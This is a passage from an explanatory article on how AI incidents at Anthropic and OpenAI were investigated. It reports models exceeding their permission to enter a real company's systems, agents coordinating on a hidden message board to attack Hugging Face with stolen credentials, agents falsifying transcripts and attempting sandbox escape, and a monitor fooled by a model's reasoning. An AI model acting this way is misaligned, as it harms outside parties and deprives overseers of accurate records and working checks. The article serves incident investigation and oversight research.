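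For Opus 4.7, whether it had permission mattered, but evidence that the company was real made almost no difference because the model had already identified the company as real. Applying a single explanation to all three incidents might have led Anthropic to choose a fix that worked for only one.

### How far does Anthropic trust the models' accounts?

Anthropic also paused the recorded runs and asked the models questions, but the answers depended on how it asked. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers when asked normally, and in 27% when the question described the answer as a private note that operators would not read. In 75% of its answers, Opus 4.7 said it had permission to enter the company's system. When Anthropic then asked who had granted the permission and whether it covered a real company's systems, the model conceded every time that it had no permission.

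An investigator who had asked only the opening question would have recorded a sincere misunderstanding about permission. The follow-up suggests that the model had never considered permission. This fits its reasoning during the re-runs, where it questioned ownership or permission in only 1.5% of runs.

Anthropic nevertheless says it trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers more than re-runs or measurements of the model's internal activity, because researchers have more experience interpreting the models' words and the other methods are sensitive to technical details. This caution is reasonable for any one experiment, but written reasoning supported the July account and re-runs helped overturn it. Re-runs therefore deserve more weight when asking what would have changed a model's behaviour.

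Another weakness of the percentages is that AI graders classified most of the results, and people could not check them all. Anthropic is more confident in comparisons between versions of a run than in any single rate, because an overly strict or lenient grader will usually affect both versions.

To study more than a handful of runs, Anthropic built simulated versions of the incidents. In one, the model could complete the task only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. The rates for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, were 31% and 33%.

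These rates don't predict how the models would behave in real use, because an AI program created each situation and tried to provoke bad behaviour. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model's reasoning also correctly treated some part of the situation as fake. The large gap between Mythos 5 and the newer models is better evidence than any of the three rates alone.

Another simulation tested whether models would try to get past the boundary of a closed test environment during ordinary programming work. Mythos 5 tried in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst of its models in all these simulations, but its chart for this one shows a higher rate, 70%, for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6.

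### Reconstructing the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI let outsiders investigate its own incident. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, describe six days of work on the company's premises.

OpenAI had meant to isolate its test agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a shared message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Investigators often could not explain an agent's behaviour from its own transcript alone, because it was acting on another agent's request. They had to match messages with the agents that wrote and read them.

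They received the data in stages:

| Visit in 2026 | Transcripts available | How much they could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | No confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | A better understanding, but from only about 30% of the relevant activity |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | A nearly complete picture of who wrote and read what |

OpenAI had selected the 285 transcripts by searching for signs of particular steps in the attack. For the last visit, it used a simpler rule and included the test runs from that week that mentioned the message board, so the investigators could describe the limits of that set.

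They measured completeness by drawing 100 random messages from the board and trying to find the agent that had written each one. In the final set, they found a likely author for 99. The 95% interval is about 95% to 99.8%, so the sample only just supports their conclusion that well over 95% of the board's activity came from agents in the set. Many transcripts had gaps, so they estimated that a little over 90% of the activity was recorded.

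In an earlier version of this check, the investigators traced only 3 of 15 messages about the attack to the 285 transcripts. OpenAI searched for the same 15 messages more thoroughly and found 6, so a failed search is weak evidence that a record doesn't exist.

The late data corrected some basic misunderstandings. The investigators had thought one recurring word referred to a phase of a joint project, but it was the name of an agent that coordinated much of the work. On the last visit, they learned that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, so an investigator also needs records that the agents can't alter.

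The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so Wijk and colleagues estimated them from tool responses that happened to include the time. They tested the method on about 139,000 known times. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes. However, the worst error was about nine hours, and the test favoured stretches of a run with many known times. The estimates would have been unnecessary if the system had recorded a start and end time for every step, as OpenTelemetry's spans do.

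A more serious gap was that the investigators could not question the model behind about 95% of the agents or re-run its decisions. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted this internal research model after the incident, and said that its own researchers had no access either. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, not to steal answers. That conclusion rests on what the agents did and wrote, and nobody has tested it with the kind of re-run that changed Anthropic's explanation.

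OpenAI had good reason to cut off access to the model, but a company can keep a dangerous model available for supervised re-runs in an isolated setting. Ezell and colleagues recommend on-site access programmes of this kind for serious incidents.

### AI readers in an investigation

Many of the transcripts contained millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so Wijk and colleagues left most of the reading to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This used roughly $400,000 in computing credits. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was also too much to check in full.

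Some of the AI readers' errors were ordinary mistakes. One left out a large amount of data when it prepared a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Benchmarks also give reason for caution, since AI models usually pick the wrong step when asked where a long run failed.

AI readers also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-looking description. The AI reader's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another AI reader to check the summary, it suggested that the summary might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change.

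Another drawback of using GPT-5.6 Sol to read the material was that about 5% of the agents in the incident ran on the same model. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it lied in its analysis, but they were not confident they would have noticed. They think a person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. But nobody could have read that much material in six days, so without the model they would realistically have known far less about the incident.

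Anthropic measured a similar weakness in an AI monitor that reviews transcripts after the fact. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning about a simulation led the monitor to classify the attack as harmless. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the actions and tool results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

Without the reasoning, the monitor would have missed the harm in the internal research model's run. It flagged that run only where the model had described the harm in its reasoning, and missed it in the tool calls and results. A company could run its monitor twice, with and without the stated reasoning, and send any case that either version flags to a person. This would produce more false alarms, but it would have caught both incidents.

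The shop could do the same with its AI judge by hiding the sentence "Refuse: 34 days exceeds 30." It sounds convincing, and without it the judge has to work out the answer itself.

### How independent was the OpenAI investigation?

OpenAI set many of the investigation's terms, although the title describes it as independent. The company limited it to events between 26 June and 13 July. That excluded a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems and the message boards its agents had used during training since May. The agreed questions also did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether OpenAI's safeguards worked.

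OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it limited verbatim quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. It also gave feedback on the draft, and the investigators then changed the emphasis and tone in places. METR took no payment, but it accepted the computing credits. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

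They still stand by their conclusions. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions apart from the redactions the report points out. They also say the company answered their questions and supplied more data each time they described a gap.

OpenAI also gave reasons for the limits it set. It chose 13 July because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face was that day, and the transcripts support this. It said many of the redactions were to protect intellectual property. When the investigators asked for broader data in early August, it said that assembling everything would take substantial extra time, but it provided most of what they needed less than two weeks later.

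The terms weaken the report mainly by limiting the questions it covers. The completeness check gives good support to its account of the message board, but readers can't learn from the report whether the attack was part of a wider pattern or whether OpenAI should have prevented it.

Anthropic has agreed to broader terms for METR's investigation of Anthropic's incidents. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and allows employees to share confidential information. Preparing for outside review had already led Anthropic to discover the missed set of transcripts.

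### When the alerts are missing

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in Anthropic's safeguards, based on a risk report the company published in August 2026. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that block requests for help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors chat with Anthropic's models and rate the answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced about 133 million exchanges.

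A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of suspicious exchanges, so none reached reviewers. The absence of alerts could have meant either that nobody was misusing the models or that the alerts weren't working.

Anthropic could still investigate because it had kept the raw transcripts. It ran Claude Sonnet 5 over everything the contractors had written, and the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and 378 came from exercises to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 random transcripts from the exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

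According to The Next Web, Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk. But staff read only flagged transcripts, so their review can't show how much misuse the model missed. Reading a random sample of unflagged exchanges would help little because misuse is so rare. Even if 3,000 sampled exchanges were all clean, up to about 0.1% of all exchanges, or 133,000, could still be harmful. Anthropic could learn more by mixing known harmful examples into the transcripts and counting how many the model flags.

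The discovery also led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk in February from "very low" to "low". Its risk report that month had not considered these platforms at all. The company now thinks it more likely that it has other gaps of this kind that it doesn't know about.

The shop could make a similar mistake if a setting that keeps test orders out of the review queue were accidentally applied to real customers. It should store the traces separately from the alerts, so that one setting can't remove both. Every day, it could also submit an invented refund request that its checks should flag, and treat a missing alert as a fault.
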